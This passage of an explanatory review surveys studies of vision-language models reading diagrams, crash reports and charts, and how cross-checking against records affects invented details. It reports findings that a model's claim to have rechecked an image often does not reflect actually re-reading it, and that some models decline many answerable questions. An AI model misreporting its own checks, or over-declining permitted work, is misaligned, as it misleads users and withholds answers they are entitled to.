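| o4-mini | 77.9 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |

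The description helped the weaker models but hurt the stronger ones. On the other problem set, FormalGeo7K, it lowered o4-mini's score from 87.7% to 82.3%. Namgoong and colleagues suggest that errors in the descriptions misled models that would otherwise have read the diagram correctly. In one of their examples, o4-mini solved a problem from the diagram alone, then failed it when given a description with a false statement about two angles.

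The source of the description may explain much of this pattern. Gemma's description came from a much stronger model, while o4-mini's was another reading of the diagram by o4-mini itself, which could add new mistakes but no new evidence.

The gains may also overstate how much the weaker models learned about the diagrams. o4-mini was prompted to describe the parts and any notable relationships, but in a published example it also calculates the angle in question, 70 degrees, which is the answer. A weaker model could copy that number without understanding the diagram any better.

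The formal list had smaller effects. On FormalGeo7K, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 83.7% to 86.6%, and a plain-language version raised it to 87.3%. Neither version raised the model's score on Geometry3K. A specialised program can apparently supply some details that a VLM misses. The researchers scored only final answers, so they didn't measure whether any of this text changed how many details the models invented.

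### A self-check on crash reports

None of these studies includes a step that compares a reading with a record. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing such a step in *SAFE*. Their system turns crash sketches and written summaries from an NHTSA database into short coded descriptions that a driving simulator can use to replay the crash. They used GPT-4o to read 50 crash reports.

The model first identifies the type of road and the vehicles' directions. The system then selects a worked example and instructions for that type of road, and the model uses them to produce the full description. Luo and colleagues call this step prompt generation.

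After each stage, a self-validator prompts GPT-4o to check whether its output, the sketch, the summary and the original request are consistent. If the output doesn't pass, the model repeats the extraction. In the published algorithm, the second attempt uses the same prompt, with no information about what was wrong, and the system doesn't check the new output.

This is a weak form of cross-check, because it involves no blind reading and the model reviews its own work.

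To measure accuracy, two people experienced in testing driving systems wrote reference descriptions for a random quarter of the reports. A report counted as correct overall only if every field was right. The table shows the percentage of reports with all fields correct in each category, averaged over five runs of the full system and three runs of each reduced version.

| | Road | Vehicles | Time and weather | Everything |
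|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.8 | 80.0 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Without prompt generation | 77.0 | 18.0 | 87.1 | 10.3 |
| Without prompt generation or self-validation | 77.0 | 18.0 | 84.7 | 12.8 |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher without the self-validator (12.8%) than with it (10.3%), but the difference is probably a single outcome. A quarter of 50 reports is 12 or 13, and a related survey in the paper used 13 randomly selected reports. If the accuracy test also used 13, three runs would give 39 outcomes for each version, with 5 fully correct without the self-validator and 4 with it. These counts are inferred because the paper doesn't give them, but the full system's results also fit a sample of 13, since 80.0% would be 52 of 65 outcomes and 93.8% would be 61 of 65.

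By the same reasoning, the fall in accuracy on time and weather from 87.1% to 84.7% amounts to a difference of about one outcome. Luo and colleagues treat it as a sign that self-validation catches errors, but this evidence is as weak as the evidence against that claim.

The study doesn't include a version with prompt generation but no self-validator, although that version would have been more useful. Without the tailored prompts, the model made so many errors that the self-validator had little chance of producing a fully correct report. With them, the self-validator might catch many of the remaining mistakes or hardly any. It missed at least one in crash 120523, where the system reported a vehicle travelling from west to east when the low-resolution sketch showed the opposite.

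The large effect of prompt generation doesn't measure invented details either, because the tailored prompts contain examples of the coding system, and removing them can cause coding mistakes. In one published output from the reduced system, the model describes a vehicle as moving north but assigns it the code for north to south. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures don't explicitly account for extraneous objects in the reconstructed scene.

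### Strengthening the influence of the crash report

In *SG-CADVLM*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent errors while the model was writing, instead of checking for them after it had answered. Their system generates a road layout and vehicle movements from a crash report and its diagram. It uses context-aware decoding, which reduces the influence of the model's background knowledge on each word.

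Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a score. Context-aware decoding calculates the scores twice, with and without the crash material, and combines them:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the material − α × score without it

Suppose the model is writing the number of lanes. With the crash material, "two" and "four" are equally likely, with a score of 2 each. Without it, "two" scores 0 and "four" still scores 2, so the support for "four" comes from background knowledge. At the researchers' setting of α = 0.7, "two" gets 1.7 × 2 − 0.7 × 0 = 3.4, while "four" gets 1.7 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.0. If these are the only candidates, the probability of "two" rises from 50% to about 80%.

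The researchers tested four versions on 109 crash reports. They built the correct road networks by hand from the crash diagrams, so the scores measure agreement with the drawings. These are the error rates with Qwen2.5-VL 72B, in percent:

| | Text only | Text and diagram | Text only, new decoding | Text and diagram, new decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of intersections | 20.2 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
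| Number of lanes | 33.0 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 23.9 |
| Road connectivity | 23.8 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.6 |

Adding the diagram to the text reduced all three errors, so the model got useful information from the diagram. But the study has no version with only the diagram, so it can't show how much the text improves the model's reading of it.

When both sources were available, the new decoding reduced counting errors but raised the connectivity error from 12.8% to 15.6%. The same happened with a Llama model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method weakens the information from the picture. This is a serious drawback for diagrams, where connections are already harder to read than parts.

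The counting errors can also hide invented details. If a drawing has four intersections and the model omits one but invents another, it still reports four and its error is zero. Counts of three and five both give an error of 25%, although only a count of five must include an invented intersection.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the system on reports where the text and diagram were made to contradict each other. It still produced a working simulation for 38.5% of the reports (about 42 of 109), down from 79.8% without the contradictions. They interpret the drop as the system refusing to continue without adequate evidence. Some failures may have been refusals, but the measure also counts invalid files as failures. The study doesn't report how often the model pointed out the contradiction.

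### Studies that count inventions

None of the diagram studies discussed so far, including the crash study, counts invented details with and without a check against an independent record, but two studies of other tasks count them with and without some kind of check.

*VeriSim* (2026) uses a language model to play patients who talk to a medical AI system. The simulated patients sometimes report symptoms that don't belong to their assigned illness. Such symptoms appeared in 24.2% of responses with no check and in 17.8% when a model was prompted to check them. The rate fell to 6.7% when the checker could also consult an external medical vocabulary, so most of the improvement came with access to that vocabulary.

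A model judge did the counting, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 300 of the 2,100 conversations. The task is easier to check than a diagram reading, though, because both the symptoms and the vocabulary are text, so the checker can look up a symptom without interpreting a line or an arrowhead.

The other study, *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025), describes a competition entry that answers questions about photographs, many of them taken with smart glasses. The system retrieves text that may help with the answer. It then produces one answer with that text and another without it, and asks the model whether the two are consistent. It also runs further checks on the answer based on the retrieved text, and can reply "I don't know".

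| | No verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| Correct answers | 27.9% | 14.4% |
| Remaining questions, mainly "I don't know" | 9.6% | 82.7% |

Verification removed about 95% of the hallucinated answers and about half of the correct ones. Much of the reduction came from declining to answer. Among the questions the system did answer, the share with hallucinations fell from 69% to 17%, whereas declining at random would have left it at 69%.

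Such caution made sense in a competition that deducted a full point for a wrong answer. It could also be useful when reading a pressure limit, but someone digitising a plant drawing would still have to read most of it themselves. The retrieved text also differed from a record because it came from general searches and might not describe the item in the photograph.

Some of the benefit credited to checking against a record may come from looking at the picture again. Liu had a Gemini model read 96 large grid drawings without a record. When the model read the upright image a second time, it transcribed 57 grids exactly. When the second reading used a rotated copy and the model also checked enlarged sections, it transcribed 86 exactly. If a study adds a record and a second look at the same time, researchers therefore can't attribute the whole improvement to the record.

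### What an accuracy gain can show

Few studies count invented details, but accuracy can stand in for those counts on some questions. Suppose a model has to choose whether the arrow between P-101 and V-201 points left or right, and the answer key comes from the drawing. Every wrong answer is then an invented direction, so each extra correct answer means one fewer invented detail.

Most questions are less restrictive, so a wrong answer can either omit something or invent it. In the flowchart study, if boxes A and B follow D, a model that lists only A has missed a box, while one that lists A, B and C has invented a connection. The main scoring method counts both answers as wrong. The rise from about 28% to 87% with source data therefore means the model gave many more correct answers, but it doesn't show how many of the avoided errors were inventions.

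For open-ended readings, accuracy can improve while inventions increase. Take a drawing with ten connections:

| | Correct connections | Missed | Invented | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| After adding a record | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.78 |

The second reading finds 90% of the true connections, up from 60% in the first, and its F1 score is slightly higher, even though F1 penalises invented connections. But the second reading contains four invented connections, while the first contained none. The reverse can also happen. In Chen and colleagues' system, hallucinations almost disappeared, but the number of correct answers fell by half.

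A record can also supply details that are true but absent from the picture. *ChartFI* (2026) had models describe charts using text from the publications where the charts appeared. The descriptions often included experimental settings and background information that a reader couldn't infer from the chart alone. Three of the researchers reviewed the descriptions item by item and removed claims they couldn't verify. Selecting the charts and checking the descriptions took them about 182 hours.

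A test that checks the model's answer against the source publication would count a detail that appears there as correct, even if the model wrongly presents it as visible in the chart.

Accuracy can rise even when the model doesn't look at the connections, as it did when Zhu and colleagues' system inferred them from tags and design rules. Reporting added connections separately from other discrepancies would have shown how many the system made up.

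## Testing the procedure and recognising its failures

Published studies don't settle how useful cross-checking is, so anyone who plans to rely on it has to test it on their own diagrams. A useful test is to compare several versions of the procedure on the same diagrams, then plant errors to see whether the procedure catches them.

### Four arms on the same diagrams

The test needs a sample of diagrams like those in the intended use, the record for each one, and an answer key. Two people should write the key by listing what each diagram shows, without seeing the record or any model's reading. The same model then works under four arrangements, or arms:

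| Arm | What the model receives | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | The image | How well the model reads unaided |
| Record only | The record | How much it can answer without looking |
| Both, no check | The image and record together | The effect of having the record |
| Both, with a check | The image and record, under the procedure being tested | The effect of the procedure |

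*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses a similar design for multiple-choice questions, with four conditions: image and text, image only, text only, and neither. The answer options and output format stay the same in all four. The condition with neither source shows how well the model can score by guessing, so it is worth adding whenever the test offers fixed options.

The most important comparison is between giving the model the diagram and the structured text with a cross-check and giving it both without one. If the model gets a second look at the diagram when it cross-checks, it should also get one when it doesn't, because looking again can help by itself.

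### Why the test needs a record-only arm

If the model scores as well from the record alone as from both sources, the diagram contributed nothing to the score. This may have happened in the crash study.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models that also received the X-rays, which scored 47.9% and 46.6%. On a subset where the correct answer was always yes, the text-only model scored 91.8% because it answered yes to nearly every question.

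A diagram test with questions only about connections that exist has the same flaw. It should also include questions about connections that don't exist, and be scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%.

Stronger models can also do well without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt told it to guess without an image than when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. The record-only arm should therefore use the same wording as the other arms, or its score may understate what the model can do from text.

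If a model refuses to answer without the image, the image can look more useful than it was. In *MMClima* (2026), a test on climate science figures, GPT-5 answered 9.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly from the caption and legend alone, and 76.2% when it also had the image. Without the image, it got only 2.9% of the yes-or-no questions right, presumably because it declined to answer most of them, since guessing would give about 50%. The record-only arm should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

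Evaluators should also score the fields that the record covers separately from those it omits, because a single total would hide differences between them. For example, the record alone may be enough for every equipment tag, while the diagram supplies all the information about control signals.

### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Invented details per diagram | All invented details, divided by the number of diagrams |
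| Omissions per diagram | Items in the answer key that are missing from the reading, divided by the number of diagrams |
| Copying rate | Planted false entries that the model reports as seen in the diagram, divided by all planted false entries |
| Correct readings overturned | Cases in which a wrong record replaces a correct blind reading, divided by all cases in which the blind reading is right and the record is wrong |
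| Conflicts left open | Conflicts without a settled value, divided by all conflicts |

These measures need to be read together. A model that reports only three parts will invent very little but omit many parts. A system that leaves every conflict open never picks the wrong value, but a person then has to resolve every conflict.

The copying rate needs a baseline, because the model might make the planted mistake even without seeing the record. Suppose the tester reverses 100 connections in the records, and the model reports that 18 of them run in the reversed direction in the drawings. If it also reverses five of those 18 in the diagram-only arm, the records probably caused about 13 of the errors.

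Hua and colleagues use another measure of copying, *selectivity*, to test whether a model reports the source the prompt asks for. Selectivity is the share of answers from the requested source minus the share from the other source. If a model asked about the diagram gives the diagram's value 82 times and the record's 18 times, its selectivity is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The measure excludes answers that match neither source, so those need a separate count.

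Under a strict record-first rule, a wrong entry overturns any correct reading it conflicts with. The share of these readings overturned is therefore always 100%, so the number of cases (16 in the earlier example of 1,000 fields) is more informative.

Scoring can introduce errors. *Enginuity* (2026), a test on diagrams from US military service manuals, reports that scores based on shared words were two to six times lower than scores based on similar meaning. A scorer that requires identical wording could count one correct claim as both an invention and an omission. Model judges can also err. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), a study of unsupported answers, human raters judged about 40% of the answers flagged by the main judge to be acceptable. A person who doesn't know which arm produced a reading should therefore check the claims scored as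 inventions.

### Planted errors and what they expose

Everyday records may contain too few errors to show how the procedure handles them. A tester can deliberately add more, and will know the right response to each.

| Planted change | Correct response | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One false entry in the record | The reading keeps the diagram's value and the check reports a conflict | Copying, or a correct reading overturned |
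| The record of another diagram | The check finds many conflicts and stops | Forcing two unrelated sources to agree |
| One entry deleted from the record | The part stays in the reading, marked as found only there | Dropping a real part because the record omits it |
| A blank diagram | The model reports that it can't see anything | Copying, or answering from background knowledge |
| One arrow or label altered in the diagram | The reading changes to match | Not reading that detail |

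Each altered record should contain only one false entry, and the false value should be plausible, because an obviously false one tests very little. The tester also needs unaltered pairs of diagrams and records to count false alarms.

A substitute record should come from a similar diagram, such as another sheet for the same plant. Ahmed and colleagues tested the equivalent change in images by pairing each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field, or a wrong one from a different field. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if an unsuitable image supported the question, before and after they trained it to decline:

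| Image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrong, different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |

Before training, blank images caused the most trouble. Training almost eliminated that problem, but similar images remained difficult. Training also made the model decline more often when the image was right, from 2.6% of the time to 14.8%. In a separate test, telling the untrained model to answer directly raised its rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 89.9%, so a planted test should use the exact prompt that the procedure will use.

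Blank diagrams are a severe test even for stronger models. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others about images they hadn't supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. An option to decline may not help. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), five open models could answer "unknown", but none did when the image was missing. Two of them did so about 80% of the time when the image was heavily obscured by noise. Because models can respond differently to missing and unreadable images, the test should include a missing file, a black page and an unreadable scan.

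When the tester alters a diagram, the model's answer should change only if the correct answer has changed. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by swapping each X-ray for another patient's, with either the same finding or the opposite one. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the finding was the opposite and 22.3% when it was the same. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% and 13.6% respectively, so its answers hardly depended on the finding.

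For the plant drawing, the tester could reverse the arrow between P-101 and V-201 in one copy and move it slightly along the pipe in another. Any changes in the model's reading of the second copy show how unstable that reading is. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports similar instability, with the addition of an irrelevant image changing about 20% of models' judgments about sentences, whether the image matched or contradicted the sentence's meaning.

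### Noticing a conflict and declining to answer

A model that gets the planted conflict wrong may have given a false answer or declined to give one. Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, argues for counting these separately. The study's benchmark, CMC-Bench, has 3,768 cases built from questions about charts and academic subjects, in which the image and text both support the right answer, only one does, or neither does. Conflict lowered the accuracy of four open models by 17 to 46 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an unsupported answer in 51.9%. A single hallucination score that included both kinds of error would hide this difference.

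Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested about 20 models on 2,775 questions that need outside evidence. They removed questions that any of four open models could answer without it. The remaining questions came with correct evidence, a mixture of correct and misleading evidence, or only misleading evidence. The table gives percentages of all answers:

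| | Correct evidence: right | Mixed evidence: right | Mixed evidence: wrong | Misleading evidence: declined | Misleading evidence: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 61.2 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 76.1 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 8.5 | 88.3 | 11.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 14.9 | 83.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0 | 45.2 | 49.5 | 13.7 | 83.9 |

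Claude Opus 4 gave few wrong answers but declined many questions that were answerable from the evidence. GPT-5 gave more correct answers than Claude Opus 4 but also more wrong ones. Newer models may do better on both counts but could still differ in this way.

Stricter instructions can reduce wrong answers, but they can also greatly reduce correct ones. With mixed evidence, the strictest prompt cut Mistral-Small-3.1's wrong answers from 25.4% to 0.9% and its correct answers from 57.7% to 9.2%. Claude Opus 4's correct answers fell less, from 37.7% to 32.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 10.3% to 5.7%.

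Moratelli and colleagues also conclude that misleading text overrides correct images, but in their tests it seems to have made Keye-1.5-8B refuse to answer more than it made the model adopt false answers. When the correct evidence was an image, the model got 9.4% of questions right alongside misleading images and 0.9% alongside misleading text. But its wrong answers also fell, from 71.4% to 16.3%, because it declined to answer 82.8% of the questions with misleading text.

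Declining still doesn't show that a model detected the conflict, because the question may just have been hard for it. Some benchmarks include direct questions about the conflict. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) uses images with planted text that conflicts with the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35.2% of these conflicts and GPT-4o mini flagged 13.9%.

*CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) has 14,690 questions about product listings and similar material with planted contradictions. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 76.8%. The paper gives the human average as 95.2%, but the 15 human task scores in its table average 91.9%, which narrows the gap between GPT-4.1 and humans from about 18 points to 15.

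The wording of the question affects what such a test measures. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) uses inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in scientific papers, but the prompt for one of its tasks states that there is an inconsistency, and the model only has to choose the right description from four. A cross-check has to find conflicts without that hint. A better test with planted conflicts has the model compare the diagram with the structured text, includes many pairs that agree, and counts both missed conflicts and false alarms.

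### How each failure shows

A model is copying from the record when its readings agree with the record much more often if it is given both the record and the drawing than if it is given the drawing alone, and when it reports planted false entries as part of the drawing. Higher agreement alone doesn't prove copying, because the record can also help the model read a smudged tag correctly.

Shared errors are harder to find because the two sources agree. The only way to detect them is to check a random sample of agreed claims against better evidence. In the earlier example, independent errors would make at most 0.6% of agreed connections wrong, or about three in a sample of 500. If the sample contains 15 wrong connections, the reading and the record probably have a common source of error.

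Inventions can also move into silent fields, where the record can't contradict them. The total may then hardly improve, as in these invented figures:

| Invented details per diagram | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fields the record covers | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Silent fields | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.2 |

A tester who scored only the covered fields would report a 73% reduction, but the reduction across all fields is 20%. This could happen if the model extrapolated from the record, adding plausible details such as a pump type or a control signal.

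A wrongly matched name usually produces several conflicts around one part. If the program matches "HEAT EXCHANGER 1" in the reading to the record's entry for "HEAT EXCHANGER 2", most of that exchanger's pipes may seem misplaced. If pairing the names differently removes all the conflicts, the match was probably wrong. The tester can check for this by changing one tag in a copy of the diagram so that it resembles another.

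Conflicts from a stale revision also tend to cluster, but in a part of the plant that engineers have changed. For these conflicts, repeated blind readings give the same value, and a person checking the drawing confirms it. Misreadings are more likely to cluster where lines cross or the scan is poor.

A model can also explain a conflict away. It might read the arrow as pointing from E-301 to V-201, call this a drafting convention, and report that the drawing agrees with the record. To catch this, the tester can have a program compare the blind reading with the record and list the conflicts, then check which ones the model's report omits. The model's explanation for each omitted conflict will often show whether it overlooked the difference or explained it away.

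A statement that the model has rechecked the drawing is weak evidence that it did. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let open models reason about an image, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer. They added a line such as "let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B answered 34.1% of the questions correctly for the new image, compared with 88.8% when it saw that image from the start.

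When the request to look again came in a new message from the user, the same model scored 85.4%, so it was able to read the new image. This is a reason to put the check in a separate message rather than make it the last step of one long prompt, as the crash study did. Shi and colleagues couldn't run the test on closed models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to those models.

### Testing whether an improvement is real

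Suppose a tester runs both two-source arms on 120 diagrams and calls a reading clean if it contains no invented details. These are the invented results:

| | Clean with the check | Not clean with the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean without the check** | 50 | 10 |
| **Not clean without the check** | 24 | 36 |

The check improved 24 diagrams and worsened 10, raising the share of clean readings from 50% to 62%. The other 86 diagrams had the same result in both arms, so they don't help to show which arm is better. McNemar's test uses only the 34 that changed. If the check made no difference, about half of them should have improved and half worsened. With *b* improved and *c* worsened:

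χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (24 − 10)² / 34 ≈ 5.76

This gives *p* ≈ 0.016, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time if the check had no effect. With a continuity correction, which adjusts for small counts, χ² is 4.97 and *p* is about 0.026. An exact calculation, which is safer when there are few changes, gives 0.024.

The result is good evidence of some improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The 95% range for the gain in clean readings is about 2 to 21 percentage points.

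Smaller effects need far more diagrams. Let *d* be the share of diagrams whose result changes in either direction, and *e* the net improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, the number of diagrams is approximately:

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *e*²))² / *e*²

If 28% of diagrams change, as in the example, the formula gives:

| Net improvement in clean readings | Diagrams needed |
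|---|---|
| 11.7 points | About 160 |
| 5 points | About 890 |
| 2.5 points | About 3,550 |

Even the 11.7-point improvement in the example would take more than 120 diagrams to detect with 80% probability. Making the readings more stable can reduce the number needed, because random changes between runs increase *d*. If only 15% of diagrams changed, detecting a five-point improvement would take about 470 diagrams instead of 890.

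McNemar's test treats a drop from six invented details to one as no improvement, because neither reading is clean. A paired bootstrap, which Ahmed and colleagues use for their error rates, can compare the number of invented details. A program picks diagrams at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and keeps each diagram's results from all the arms together. It calculates the difference in invented details between the arms, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of those differences gives the likely range. If many of the diagrams come from the same plant, they may share symbols and drafting habits, so the program should pick whole plants, with all their diagrams, instead of single diagrams.
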